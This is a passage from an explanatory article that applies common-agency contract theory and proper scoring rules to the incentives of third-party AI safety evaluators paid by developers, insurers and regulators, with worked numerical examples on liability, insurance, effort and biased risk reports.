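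When the principals' interests fully conflict, the outcome only moves money between them. Suppose a developer claims 20 from its insurer after an accident. The policy pays unless the developer broke the policy's safety conditions, and the two sides ask an evaluator to decide whether it did. Investigating would cost the evaluator 1. By the formula, the developer offers the evaluator 20 for a finding of compliance, and the insurer charges the evaluator 20 for the same finding. The offers cancel, so the evaluator earns nothing from either finding and has no reason to investigate.

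Bernheim and Whinston's zero-sum corollary covers the case where the principals' stakes cancel exactly. Any money spent on the evaluator's work then reduces their combined payoff, so the equilibrium action is the one that costs least to obtain. A costly evaluation therefore does not take place, however much each side has at stake. Bernheim and Whinston state the corollary for a risk-averse agent, but their result for risk-neutral agents leads to the same conclusion. In the example, their model doesn't determine whether the evaluator will write "complied" or "did not comply", because both cost the same without an investigation.

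Parties whose interests are fully opposed do pay for arbitrators, often because they agreed to before the dispute. When a developer and an insurer negotiate a policy, both gain from a safety condition that someone will check, because it makes the developer more careful and allows a lower premium. Their interests conflict only partly at that stage and become fully opposed only after an accident, so it makes sense to choose the evaluator and agree on its payment terms beforehand.

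Stakes can also partly cancel when rival developers use the same evaluator. Suppose one developer gains 10 from clearance, but 9 of that comes from customers it takes from a rival that shares its evaluator. Clearance is then worth only 1 to the parties together. Honest testing yields 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2, while flagging the model without testing it yields zero. With L at 28, blanket clearance is worse than either. The evaluator's clients would jointly favour an unfounded warning, even though most models are safe and customers might benefit from having both developers' models on the market.

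### People without a contract

Suppose the dangerous model would also cause 95 in harm to people who have no contract with the evaluator, such as patients of a hospital whose systems it disables. If the developer is the only principal, it still prefers blanket clearance, which yields it 9, to honest testing, which yields it 7. When everyone's losses are counted, blanket clearance yields 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, and honest testing yields 7. The developer's choice therefore makes it 2 better off and society as a whole 17 worse off. The developer would make the same choice if the harm to outsiders were 95,000, because the sum that determines the contracts excludes that harm.

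Efficiency in this theory means efficiency for the parties to the contracts. Bernheim and Whinston's *Exclusive Dealing* (1998) covers manufacturers that sell through a shared retailer. One of its main principles is that the form of representation that emerges maximises the joint surplus of the manufacturers and the retailer, which leaves out shoppers. Competing firms that share a sales agent can end up charging the cartel price, which is efficient for the firms but harms their customers.

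Companies' duties to inform people about risk similarly follow contracts. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The omission is no surprise, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but nobody owes the public an equivalent document.

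An evaluator will take account of outsiders' losses only if someone who influences its pay bears those losses. Liability law, insurers and regulators can each bring some of them into L.

### Liability law

People harmed by a product can sue, and contributors to Lawfare, an American legal publication, argue that the prospect of costly judgments can push AI developers towards safer practices. In the example, the developer already bears 5, so courts would need to make it bear only a little more than 10 of the outsiders' 95 for the combined interests to favour honest testing. If one victim in nine recovered in full, L would be about 15.6. Liability can therefore be enough to support an accurate report even when most victims are not compensated.

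Even one in nine may be optimistic for frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability (liability without proof of fault), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer keeps the evidence about design, training and safety decisions to itself. It also complains that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. If such a company has no dealings with the evaluator, L again excludes its losses.

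A developer also can't lose more than it owns. If it had only 12, even perfect courts could not raise L above 12, and it would still prefer blanket clearance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks which real developers could not pay a sudden liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay. Smaller start-ups probably could not, and Trout was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments use mid-2025 finances, when Anthropic's valuation was around $60 billion, so they may understate what the largest start-ups could pay now.

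Some harms would cost more than any company could pay. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema, points out that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and that nobody could sue over human extinction. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. This would raise L above a single company's assets if the other companies also had some influence over the evaluator. It would also give rival developers a reason other than lost sales to want each other's dangerous models flagged.

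Scholars disagree about how far to rely on liability. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and stresses how much society depends on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating those risks properly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability may reduce risk but could also greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury, and leave them worse off overall. This could happen even under a rule that raises L above the threshold for honest testing.

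### Insurers

An insurer can have a stake in more losses than any one of its customers bears. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire-resistant houses, which also protect the neighbours. Each owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the street gains from it. Similarly, an insurer that covers both an AI developer and the hospitals and banks that use its model would have a stake in all their losses. The hospitals and banks would then have some influence over the evaluator through the insurer, without paying the evaluator themselves.

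This works only for losses that insurers agree to cover, and many are withdrawing AI cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Some specialist insurers offer AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. If the insurer in the example excluded AI losses, L would fall from 28 back to 5, and the developer would again prefer blanket clearance.

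The developers' own insurance cover is also small. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). These amounts concern copyright claims and other fairly ordinary lawsuits.

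Catastrophes are the larger gap. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers are therefore most useful as stand-ins where harms are moderate, unless a law requires them or their customers to arrange cover for the worst harms.

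Even for the harms it covers, an insurer represents victims' interests only incidentally. It loses no money on an injury that never leads to a claim, and CSIS observes that insurers have no duty to weigh public interests beyond their own losses.

### Regulators

A regulator can fine the evaluator whenever it clears a model that proves dangerous, without waiting for victims to sue. A developer that wants blanket clearance must then cover the fine as well, or the evaluator will refuse the job. With a fine of 12, blanket clearance leaves the developer with 10 − 1 − 2.4 = 6.6, so it prefers honest testing, which leaves it with 7. Any fine above 10 is enough, even though the harm to outsiders is 95. Fining the developer instead would work equally well if both can pay, because only the total fine matters.

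The officials who set the fine will not necessarily count every victim. Bernheim and Whinston mention the common complaint that government agencies pursue narrow legislative mandates at the expense of other agencies' goals. A data-protection authority might fine an evaluator for missing a privacy flaw but have no interest in whether the model helps people make weapons. If the authority counted only a tenth of the outsiders' harm, L would be 14.5, just below the threshold.

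Officials can also set L too high. In the example, a very large L does no harm because the tests are perfect, so honest testing never clears a dangerous model. Suppose instead that the tests miss one dangerous model in ten. Honest testing then yields 7.2 − 0.02L, which beats blanket clearance once L exceeds about 15.6 but falls below zero once L exceeds 360. Above 360, the parties would rather have the evaluator flag every model without testing any. A regulator that expects to be blamed for a catastrophe could easily push L that high, and readers would then learn as little from the warnings as from blanket clearance.

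## Effort that no principal can see

In the examples so far, the principals' combined interests could determine what the evaluator did because the evaluator was risk-neutral and could pay any penalty it owed. Few evaluation firms meet both conditions. A small firm is likely to be risk-averse, and it may not have $5 million to pay each time it clears a dangerous model. In either case, separate contracts tend to get less work from the evaluator than a joint contract would, and the shortfall grows with the number of principals.

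### Theorem 4: a share of the gain, all of the cost

The risk-averse evaluator described earlier gets satisfaction from money equal to the square root of its pay in thousands of dollars. Its contract for thorough testing paid $225,000 for a confirmed result (a 90 per cent chance) and $25,000 otherwise, an average of $205,000. Suppose the evaluator can now vary its effort smoothly, and a principal wants slightly more effort.

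The principal has to widen the gap between the two payments without making the contract less attractive overall. It could raise the evaluator's satisfaction after a confirmed result from 15 to 15.1 and lower it after a missed flaw from 5 to 4.1, which leaves the average at 14. The payments become $228,010 and $16,810. Average pay rises by $1,890 to $206,890, which compensates the evaluator for bearing more risk.

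Cooperating principals would make this change if the better testing were worth more than $1,890 to them after they paid the bonuses for better results. Principals who act separately face what Bernheim and Whinston describe as a free-rider problem, in which each weighs 1/J of the gain from more effort against the full extra cost of inducing it. With three principals, the better testing must be worth more than $5,670 to them jointly before any of them will pay for it.

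Their Theorem 4 gives conditions under which this intuition holds. Effort must be a single quantity that the evaluator can vary smoothly and would rather keep low, and the evaluator must be strictly risk-averse. The cheapest way to get a little more effort must also widen the spread of pay, as in the example, by adding more to high payments than to low ones. A dollar means less to the evaluator when it is already well paid, so a wider spread that leaves it equally satisfied on average always costs more.

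Under these conditions, the principals' combined profit would rise if they jointly arranged for slightly more effort than the equilibrium provides. To conclude that equilibrium effort is below the cooperative level, Bernheim and Whinston also need combined profit to be concave in effort, so that it has a single peak. Otherwise, combined profit could have a minor peak just above the equilibrium level of effort and its highest peak at a lower level.

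### A linear version

Theorem 4 gives only the direction of the error. A simpler model, associated with the economist Avinash Dixit's work on government, also gives its size. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, works through the model.

The evaluator chooses effort e at a cost of e²/2. The principals see a result equal to e plus random noise with variance v. All contracts are linear, so the evaluator's total pay is a fixed fee h plus s for each unit of the result. The slope s measures the strength of the incentive. If r measures the evaluator's risk aversion, its payoff is

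h + s·e − e²/2 − rvs²/2.

The last part is the cost of bearing risk. The evaluator does best by setting effort equal to the slope, e = s.

Suppose each unit of effort is worth B to the principals together. Under a joint contract, they have to cover the evaluator's effort cost and its risk cost, which leaves them with Bs − s²/2 − rvs²/2. This is highest when

s = B/(1 + rv).

Now suppose they write separate contracts, and each unit of effort is worth bᵢ to principal i. That principal can offset the other offers and choose the total slope itself, as in the general model. It then benefits from each unit of effort in two ways, because it gains bᵢ directly and also captures s₋ᵢ, the amount that the others pay for each unit. Its preferred total slope satisfies

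bᵢ + s₋ᵢ = (1 + rv)s.

Adding up these conditions for all J principals gives B + (J − 1)s = J(1 + rv)s, and therefore

s = B/(1 + Jrv).

With B = 1 and rv = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Number of separate principals | Total slope and effort | Principals' combined payoff, relative to a joint contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 61% |

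Adding a second principal reduces effort by a quarter but lowers the principals' combined payoff by only 6 per cent, because they also pay the evaluator less. They may therefore see little reason to coordinate. Customers who rely on the evaluation without paying for it also get a quarter less testing, but they have no saving to offset the loss.

If r is zero, the slope is B for any number of principals, which agrees with Theorem 2 for risk-neutral agents. There is also no loss if v is zero, because the principals can then infer the evaluator's effort exactly from the result. Better measurement can partly make up for poor coordination. Two principals who halve the noise get a slope of 0.67, the same as one joint contract with the original noise.

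Each principal's slope is bᵢ − rvs. Suppose better testing is worth 0.8 per unit to an insurer and 0.2 to a developer. The total slope is then 0.50, with 0.55 from the insurer and −0.05 from the developer. Although the developer gains from good testing, its contract charges the evaluator slightly for good results. This charge offsets part of the insurer's bonus, which reduces the evaluator's risk, so the evaluator accepts a lower fixed fee.

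### Several tasks

The same thing happens on a larger scale when the principals care about different parts of the work. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model helps people do harm and also reviews the developer's security. Each unit of effort on the misuse tests is worth 1 to the insurer and nothing to the developer, and the reverse is true for the security review. If the tasks don't affect each other's cost and rv is again 0.5, the slopes are as follows.

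| | Insurer | Developer | Total | Under a joint contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse tests | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Security review | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Each principal rewards its own task more strongly than a joint contract would, and discourages the other task. The developer charges the evaluator for good results on misuse tests, even if it has nothing against those tests. The charge leads the evaluator to do less work and bear less risk, so it will accept a smaller fee from the developer. The developer ignores the resulting loss to the insurer.

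*Incentives for Effort* gives a simple remedy for this case. If neither principal can see the other's result, or a rule stops them from basing payments on it, each sets a slope of 0.67 for its own task and the loss disappears. According to the notes, this separation is hard to achieve in practice, especially in politics. It would also be hard in AI evaluation if the insurer and the developer read the same report.

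The remedy can also make incentives too strong if the tasks compete for the same testers. Suppose each unit of effort on one task adds 0.5 to the cost of a further unit on the other. A joint contract would then set both slopes at 0.57, because rewarding one task draws effort away from the other. Two principals who each pay only for their own task ignore that effect and set their slopes at 0.73. The evaluator then works harder than it would under a joint contract, and the principals pay too much for the risk it bears.

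All of this assumes that the principals can measure both tasks. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the narrow skills that the tests cover, and that a fixed wage might be better. Similarly, if an insurer pays for each documented flaw, the evaluator could produce a long list of easily documented flaws and neglect the open-ended exploration that might reveal a new kind of danger. The other principals would then get the same unbalanced evaluation.

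*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a scheme for an agent with several tasks and several principals. The scheme uses contingent monitoring, which means that a principal checks one task or not depending on what has happened elsewhere. If the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as it grows richer, the scheme can make its tasks complementary, so that a reward for one encourages work on the others. Some principals would need to control only the tasks they had assigned. The condition on wealth matters a good deal here, because a firm that depends on each new contract to stay in business may never grow rich enough to become less averse to risk.

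### When the evaluator cannot pay a penalty

Risk aversion is not needed for separate contracts to fail. Return to the example in which a fifth of models are dangerous, testing costs $1 million, clearance is worth $10 million to the developer, and the release of a dangerous model costs the parties $L million. The evaluator is risk-neutral, but its total pay can no longer fall below zero. (Amounts are again in millions.)

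The principals used to charge the evaluator 5 for clearing a dangerous model. Now the worst they can do is pay it nothing, so they pay nothing for wrong reports and have to pay more for correct ones. An evaluator that clears every model untested still gets paid for the safe ones, so testing is worth its cost only if a correct warning pays at least 1/0.2 = 5. An evaluator that flags every model untested still gets paid for the dangerous ones, so a correct clearance must pay at least 1/0.8 = 1.25.

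An honest evaluator then receives 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 on average for work that costs 1, which leaves it a rent of 1. The principals cannot avoid paying this rent, because the evaluator could earn 1 without doing any work by either clearing everything or flagging everything.

Even principals who cooperate must account for this. Honest testing leaves them 8 − 2 = 6, while blanket clearance costs nothing and leaves them 10 − 0.2L. They therefore choose honest testing only if L is at least 20, compared with 15 when the evaluator could pay penalties.

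With J separate principals, the test in Lemma 1 adds J − 1 times the difference between what the existing total contract would pay for an action and what a new one would pay. If honest testing is the equilibrium, switching to blanket clearance must not do better:

6 ≥ 10 − 0.2L + (J − 1) × 1.

The 1 at the end is what the existing contract would pay an evaluator that cleared everything. Rearranging gives L ≥ 15 + 5J.

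For blanket clearance to be the equilibrium, the existing contract pays nothing, and honest testing would cost 2 on average. The condition is

10 − 0.2L ≥ 8 − 2J,

which gives L ≤ 10 + 10J.

| Number of separate principals | Honest testing is an equilibrium if L is at least | Blanket clearance is an equilibrium if L is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 50 |

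In the earlier example with the developer and the insurer, L was 28, so both outcomes were possible. Now suppose the insurer passes half its risk to a second insurer, which writes its own contract with the evaluator. L is still 28, and the tests cost the same and work just as well, but with three principals, blanket clearance is the only possible outcome.

Suppose the three principals start with contracts that support honest testing and divide the gains equally. The second insurer could change its contract to charge the evaluator whatever the other two principals pay it, bring the evaluator's total pay down to almost nothing, and have it clear every model untested. The principals' combined payoff would fall from 6 to 4.4, and the second insurer's third of that loss would be about 0.53. But under the existing contracts, an evaluator that cleared everything would earn 1 on average, two thirds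 of it from the other principals. The second insurer would collect that 0.67 and come out 0.13 ahead.

The principal would in effect be taking part of the evaluator's rent at the other principals' expense. With two principals, the same move would cost 0.80 and bring in 0.50, so neither would make it. When the evaluator could pay penalties, it earned no rent, and the threshold was 15 regardless of the number of principals.

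With two principals, the bad outcome is a failure of coordination. Each gets 3 from honest testing and only 2.2 from blanket clearance (if they share the gains equally), so a conversation might be enough to move them to honest testing. With three principals, talking isn't enough, because each would gain by breaking an agreement to support honest testing. They would need a binding joint contract.

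If clearance is worth V, testing costs c and the chance of danger is d, honest testing requires

L ≥ V + (J + 1)c/d.

Each additional principal therefore raises the threshold by c/d, the average cost of finding one dangerous model. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, the threshold for L would be 310 with two principals and 410 with three.

The table stops at four principals because it then becomes important that the evaluator can also flag every model without testing any. This takes no more effort than clearing every model untested, and the principals prefer it once L exceeds 50. With four or more principals and an L above 50, flagging everything is itself an equilibrium. With more than seven principals, honest testing is impossible however large L is, because each principal would gain too much by extracting the rent and having the evaluator flag everything.

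### Payments that can only go one way

In the example, only the evaluator's total pay had to stay above zero, so the second insurer could charge it money that the others had provided. Often a principal can't charge the evaluator at all. Lefebvre and Martimort compare the two restrictions in their model of interest groups and a policy-maker, whose effort e is also the probability that a reform passes. The policy-maker is like an evaluator whose effort determines the probability of finding a hidden flaw.

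If effort e costs e²/2 and the principals gain a total of S from success, the first-best effort is S. When total pay cannot be negative, the principals have to leave the policy-maker a rent, and effort under a joint contract is only S/2. With n separate principals, effort falls to S/(n + 1), because each tries to reduce the whole rent and ignores the effect on the others. For S = 0.9, effort is 0.45 with a joint contract, 0.30 with two separate principals and 0.13 with six.

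If no principal can charge the policy-maker, some principals may pay nothing. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to an insurer and 0.3 to a developer. The insurer alone would pay 0.4 for success and get an effort of 0.4. At that level, extra effort would add 0.4 per unit to the rent, but it is worth only 0.3 per unit to the developer, so the developer pays nothing. The developer still gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on average from work that the insurer pays for, while the insurer keeps 0.16 on average after paying. With two principals and this cost of effort, the weaker one contributes only if its stake is more than half of the stronger one's.

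Concentrated stakes therefore lead to more work. If success is worth 0.8 to one principal and nothing to another, effort is 0.40. If it is worth 0.4 to each, both pay, but effort falls to 0.27. When customers share a fixed total benefit equally, effort tends towards zero as their number grows. When each new customer brings its own benefit, effort rises with the number of customers, though free-riding still limits it. Several insurers that divide a single risk are closer to the first case, and an evaluation whose findings any number of customers can use is closer to the second.

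Lefebvre and Martimort also study principals with opposite interests. Suppose search effort e costs the evaluator e²/1.6, and an insurer gains 1 if the evaluator finds a flaw. If the insurer is the only principal, effort is 0.40. Suppose there is also a developer that gains 0.9 if the evaluator finds nothing. The developer then pays 0.10 for a clean result, the insurer pays 0.55 for a flaw, and effort falls to 0.36, even though neither pays the evaluator to lie.

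A developer that valued a clean result at only 0.6 would pay nothing for it. The evaluator would find nothing 60 per cent of the time anyway, so most of the developer's money would go on clean results that it would have got for free. Paying for a clean result in this way is therefore worthwhile only if the developer values it highly. This is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to payments that depend on a single result, and the developer may have cheaper ways to discourage a search.

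### Linear contracts when the principals know little

The calculations above assume that the principals know exactly what the evaluator can do and how likely each result is. They also show how sensitive the contracts are to these details. Recent research looks for contracts that perform tolerably well when the principals know much less.

*Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) studies investors who each finance one project and share a manager. The investors know only some of the actions available to the manager, and each judges a contract by the least it could earn, whatever other actions the manager turns out to have. For an evaluator, an unknown action might be a new automated test or a shortcut that nobody has thought to forbid.

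An investor facing this uncertainty always has a best response that is a linear contract, which ties the investor's payoff to the manager's total income. An action that raises the manager's income then raises the investor's too, so the manager cannot exploit an unforeseen action at the investor's expense. When all the investors use such contracts, the manager and each investor receive fixed shares of the total output of all the projects, apart from fixed transfers between the investors, and no investor tries to steer the manager towards its own project.

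The manager's share of output determines how motivated it is, and competition between investors lowers that share if only the manager's total pay is protected. Suppose two investors know of one productive action, which yields 100 on average and costs the manager 25. If they colluded, they would give the manager half of the output. If they competed, by the formulas of Marku and colleagues, each would take about 29 per cent and leave the manager with 42 per cent. Competing investors take more because each ignores what the other loses when the manager is less motivated.

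The ranking reverses if every investor's payment must be non-negative. An investor can then take a share of the other project's output only by paying the manager a fixed fee. This makes free-riding expensive, and the manager's share is higher than under collusion. If there is no limit on what the manager can lose, the outcome is fully efficient, as in Bernheim and Whinston's risk-neutral case.

That reversal seems to conflict with Lefebvre and Martimort, who find free-riding even when every payment must be non-negative. The results differ because their interest groups all care about one outcome, so a group can free-ride by paying less, whereas the investors want protection against unknown actions and have to buy a share of each other's output to get it. The investors' case is also more demanding, because an investor can be sure of a positive payoff only if it knows of an action that yields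 more, after its cost, than the most the other project could ever produce. An insurer and a developer that both care whether an evaluator finds a particular flaw are more like the interest groups.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, from April 2026, assumes instead that the principals know the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around that average. They too judge contracts by the worst case. For any set of contracts the principals might offer, another set made up only of fixed fees and constant rates is at least as good for every principal in the worst case. This is because average pay under such contracts depends only on the average result, so an unexpected pattern of results can't change the evaluator's incentives.

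This theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists. The paper proves existence separately for cases where the principals' benefits are concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort adds no more benefit than the last, and the cost of effort follows a power law, meaning that doubling effort multiplies its cost by 2 to the power k, with k above 1. In the equilibrium with n principals, the total marginal benefit of effort equals n(k − 1) + 1 times its marginal cost, whereas the two are equal at the first best. If k = 2, as for an effort cost of e²/2, the multiple is n + 1. With a constant benefit per unit of effort, effort is then S/(n + 1), which Lefebvre and Martimort also find by a different method.

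The paper also gives a formula for the share of the first-best surplus, including the agent's gains, that two principals achieve. With k = 2 and a constant benefit per unit of effort, they achieve 56 per cent, against 75 per cent under a joint linear contract. If the benefit grows only with the square root of effort, the figures are 85 and 93 per cent. The second case may describe software testing better, since the first weeks usually reveal the most obvious flaws. If so, the loss from separate contracts would normally be fairly modest. It would be larger where further testing kept finding serious problems, which is also where testing would be most valuable.

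These contracts protect principals who don't know the spread of results, but the principals still have to know the averages. An insurer with records of thousands of repeated tests might know how many flaws an extra week of work finds on average. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes, where a single event could determine the average.

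## Paying for accuracy: what happens when scoring rules are added together

So far the evaluator has either cleared a model or flagged it as dangerous. An insurer setting a premium would rather have a probability, such as a 25 per cent chance that the model will cause serious harm within a year. The principals can pay the evaluator directly for the accuracy of that probability. If each principal pays only for accuracy, the evaluator still does best by reporting the probability it believes, however many principals there are.

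### The quadratic rule

Call the reported probability r, and let y be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a principal pays

K − A(r − y)².

K is a fixed fee, and A, the accuracy weight, determines how much an error costs the evaluator. If A is $10 million and the evaluator reports 0.25, it loses $5.6 million if the harm occurs and $0.6 million if it doesn't. With K at zero and A at one, this is the Brier score, one of the standard rules that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) review in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

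An evaluator that believes the probability is p expects to receive

K − A[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = K − A[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The report r affects only the term (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p. A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if no report earns the evaluator more on average than their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The quadratic rule is strictly proper.

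Many reasonable-looking payment formulas reward misreporting. Suppose a principal deducts the absolute difference between the report r and the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, rather than its square. An evaluator that believes the probability of y = 1 is 0.25 then loses 0.375 on average by reporting 0.25 but only 0.25 by reporting zero, so it reports zero.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives a general test for whether a scoring rule is proper, meaning that an evaluator can't expect to earn more by misreporting its belief. Each report is a bet that pays one amount if the harm occurs and another if it doesn't, so its expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the probability of harm. An honest evaluator's expected payment at each belief forms a curve on the same graph. The rule is proper if this curve is convex and the line for each report touches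 the curve at that report. A convex curve never falls below these lines, so no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one.

### Why the sum is still proper

Suppose J principals each use a proper rule, and let Eᵢ(r, p) be what the evaluator expects from principal i if it believes p and reports r. Because each rule is proper, Eᵢ(r, p) ≤ Eᵢ(p, p) for every principal. Adding up these inequalities gives

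E₁(r, p) + … + E_J(r, p) ≤ E₁(p, p) + … + E_J(p, p),

so the total is proper too. It is strictly proper if at least one of the rules is.

The principals don't have to use the same formula, agree on the weights or know what the others pay. If they all use the quadratic rule, their weights simply add up. A developer with a weight of 3, an insurer with 5 and a regulator with 2 give the evaluator a total A of 10. (Weights and payments are in millions of dollars from here on, unless a dollar sign shows otherwise.)

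The scoring rules have to score the same event. If the insurer counts any large claim as serious harm and the developer counts only disasters, one number can't be right for both. The evaluator's best single report is then an average of its beliefs about the two events, using the principals' accuracy weights.

The evaluator also has to be risk-neutral. If K and A are both 10, an evaluator whose satisfaction is the square root of its total pay will report about 0.31 when it believes the probability is 0.25, because the higher report increases its pay in the worst case.

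### Paying for the work as well as the number

Accuracy payments also give the evaluator a reason to test. In the earlier example, thorough tests raise its estimate from 20 to 65 per cent one time in four and lower it to 5 per cent otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, the tests increase its expected pay by A times the variance of the post-test estimate, which is 0.0675A in millions of dollars. If the tests cost $600,000, the evaluator recovers that cost once A reaches about 8.9. The three principals' combined weight of 10 is enough because it adds $675,000 to expected pay, whereas the insurer's weight alone would add only $337,500.

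Free-riding is still possible. If the insurer cuts its weight from 5 to 3, hoping the others will make up the difference, and they don't, the total falls to 8 and the tests are no longer worth running. The evaluator then honestly reports 20 per cent, the estimate everyone already had.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that all proper rules encourage honest reporting equally, but differ in how strongly they encourage an expert to gather costly information. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to what actually happened. Suppose this rule and the quadratic rule are both scaled so that the tests above are worth $675,000 to the evaluator. Now suppose a rarer danger has a probability of one in 1,000, and tests for it raise that to one in ten in one case out of 100 and otherwise rule it out. These tests are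 worth only $990 to the evaluator under the quadratic rule, but about $16,600 under the logarithmic one. But the logarithmic rule sets no limit on what an evaluator can lose if it reports a probability close to zero and the harm occurs, and no evaluator with limited assets could cover an unlimited loss.

### One principal who pays for a low number

Suppose the developer pays the evaluator less the higher the reported risk is, with the payment falling by b for each unit of r. The evaluator then expects

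K − A[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] − br.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives −2A(r − p) − b = 0, and therefore

r = p − b/(2A).

With A = 10, b = 2 and a true belief of 0.25, the best report is 0.15. By understating the risk, the evaluator gains $200,000 from the developer and loses $100,000 in accuracy payments.

Readers who knew A and b could add the ten percentage points back. But the report can't fall below zero, so an evaluator reports zero whether it believes 1 per cent or 9 per cent, and readers can't tell which. They would also rarely know the terms of the contracts.

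The developer's payment distorts the evaluator's report far more than it distorts the evaluator's work. Tests don't change the evaluator's belief on average, so they don't change the average amount the developer's payment costs the evaluator, unless a report falls to zero. In the example, the report falls to zero when the tests lower the belief to 5 per cent, but the tests are still worth $656,000 to the evaluator.

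A regulator that pays the evaluator for higher numbers will not reliably correct the bias. When several parties make such payments, b is their sum, and the report is honest only if b is zero. If the regulator pays 1.5 per unit of reported risk, b is 0.5 and the report is 0.225, which is still too low. If it pays 3, the evaluator overstates the risk and reports 0.30. Adding principals who pay only for accuracy is safer, since a total weight of 50 on accuracy would reduce the original error from ten percentage points to two.

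Developers usually care more about whether they can release the model than about each percentage point of reported risk. Suppose the regulator allows release if the reported risk is at most 20 per cent, and the developer pays the evaluator a $100,000 bonus upon release. If the evaluator believes the risk is p but reports 0.20, it loses A(p − 0.20)². With A at 10, this loss is smaller than the bonus for any belief between 20 and 30 per cent, so the evaluator reports 20 per cent for all of them. It still reports beliefs of 15 or 40 per cent truthfully.

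Boutilier studies experts who have such an interest in the decision, such as a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will hire if rain is likely. His remedy is to pay the expert by a proper scoring rule and deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision. Here, the regulator would charge the evaluator $100,000 whenever the release goes ahead. If the regulator knows only that the evaluator's interest lies within a range $100,000 wide, and deducts the midpoint, Boutilier's bounds imply that with A = 10 the report can be wrong by at most ten percentage points. Halving that maximum error requires four times the accuracy weight.

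### When the developer can write any contract

The analysis so far treats A as fixed, but a principal in Bernheim and Whinston's model can undo the others' offers. Suppose the other principals supply the weight of 10, and the developer promises to refund most of the evaluator's accuracy penalties by paying it 8(r − y)². The total weight falls to 2, and with b still at 2, an evaluator whose belief is 0.25 now reports zero.

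The refund costs the developer $2 million on average, but the developer's contract leaves the evaluator $1.375 million better off, so the developer can lower its fixed fee by that amount. Its net cost is $625,000, which equals what the others save in accuracy payments because the report is so inaccurate. In general, shifting the report by d costs the developer Ad², where A is the weight the others supply.

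Moving a borderline report from 25 per cent to the 20 per cent needed for release costs only $25,000. If release is worth $10 million to the developer, the other principals would need an accuracy weight of $4 billion to make the purchase unprofitable. They could instead respond with unrestricted contracts of their own, but the outcome would then depend on the principals' combined interests again, and scoring rules would add nothing.

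Honest reporting therefore depends on what each principal is allowed to pay for. If a regulator or a binding agreement limited every principal to a fixed fee and a positive accuracy weight, the sum property would guarantee honesty whatever the principals wanted. The limit would also have to cover informal rewards, such as the prospect of next year's contract.

### One principal can buy both learning and honesty

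Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, examine how much a single principal can achieve when it can't observe the agent's investigation or verify the findings the agent reports. The agent can investigate in any way it likes, at a cost that rises with how much it learns. The truth eventually comes out, and the agent's pay can depend on it.

They find that the principal can get the agent to learn any amount short of certainty and report the result honestly, whereas in the standard theory of hidden effort the principal cannot induce some levels of effort. The results differ because a contract with a payment for each combination of report and truth makes each report a bet, and the agent investigates to choose well among the bets. The gaps between the payments for different reports determine how much the agent learns, so the principal can raise or lower all the payments for a given truth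 by the same amount without affecting the agent's choices.

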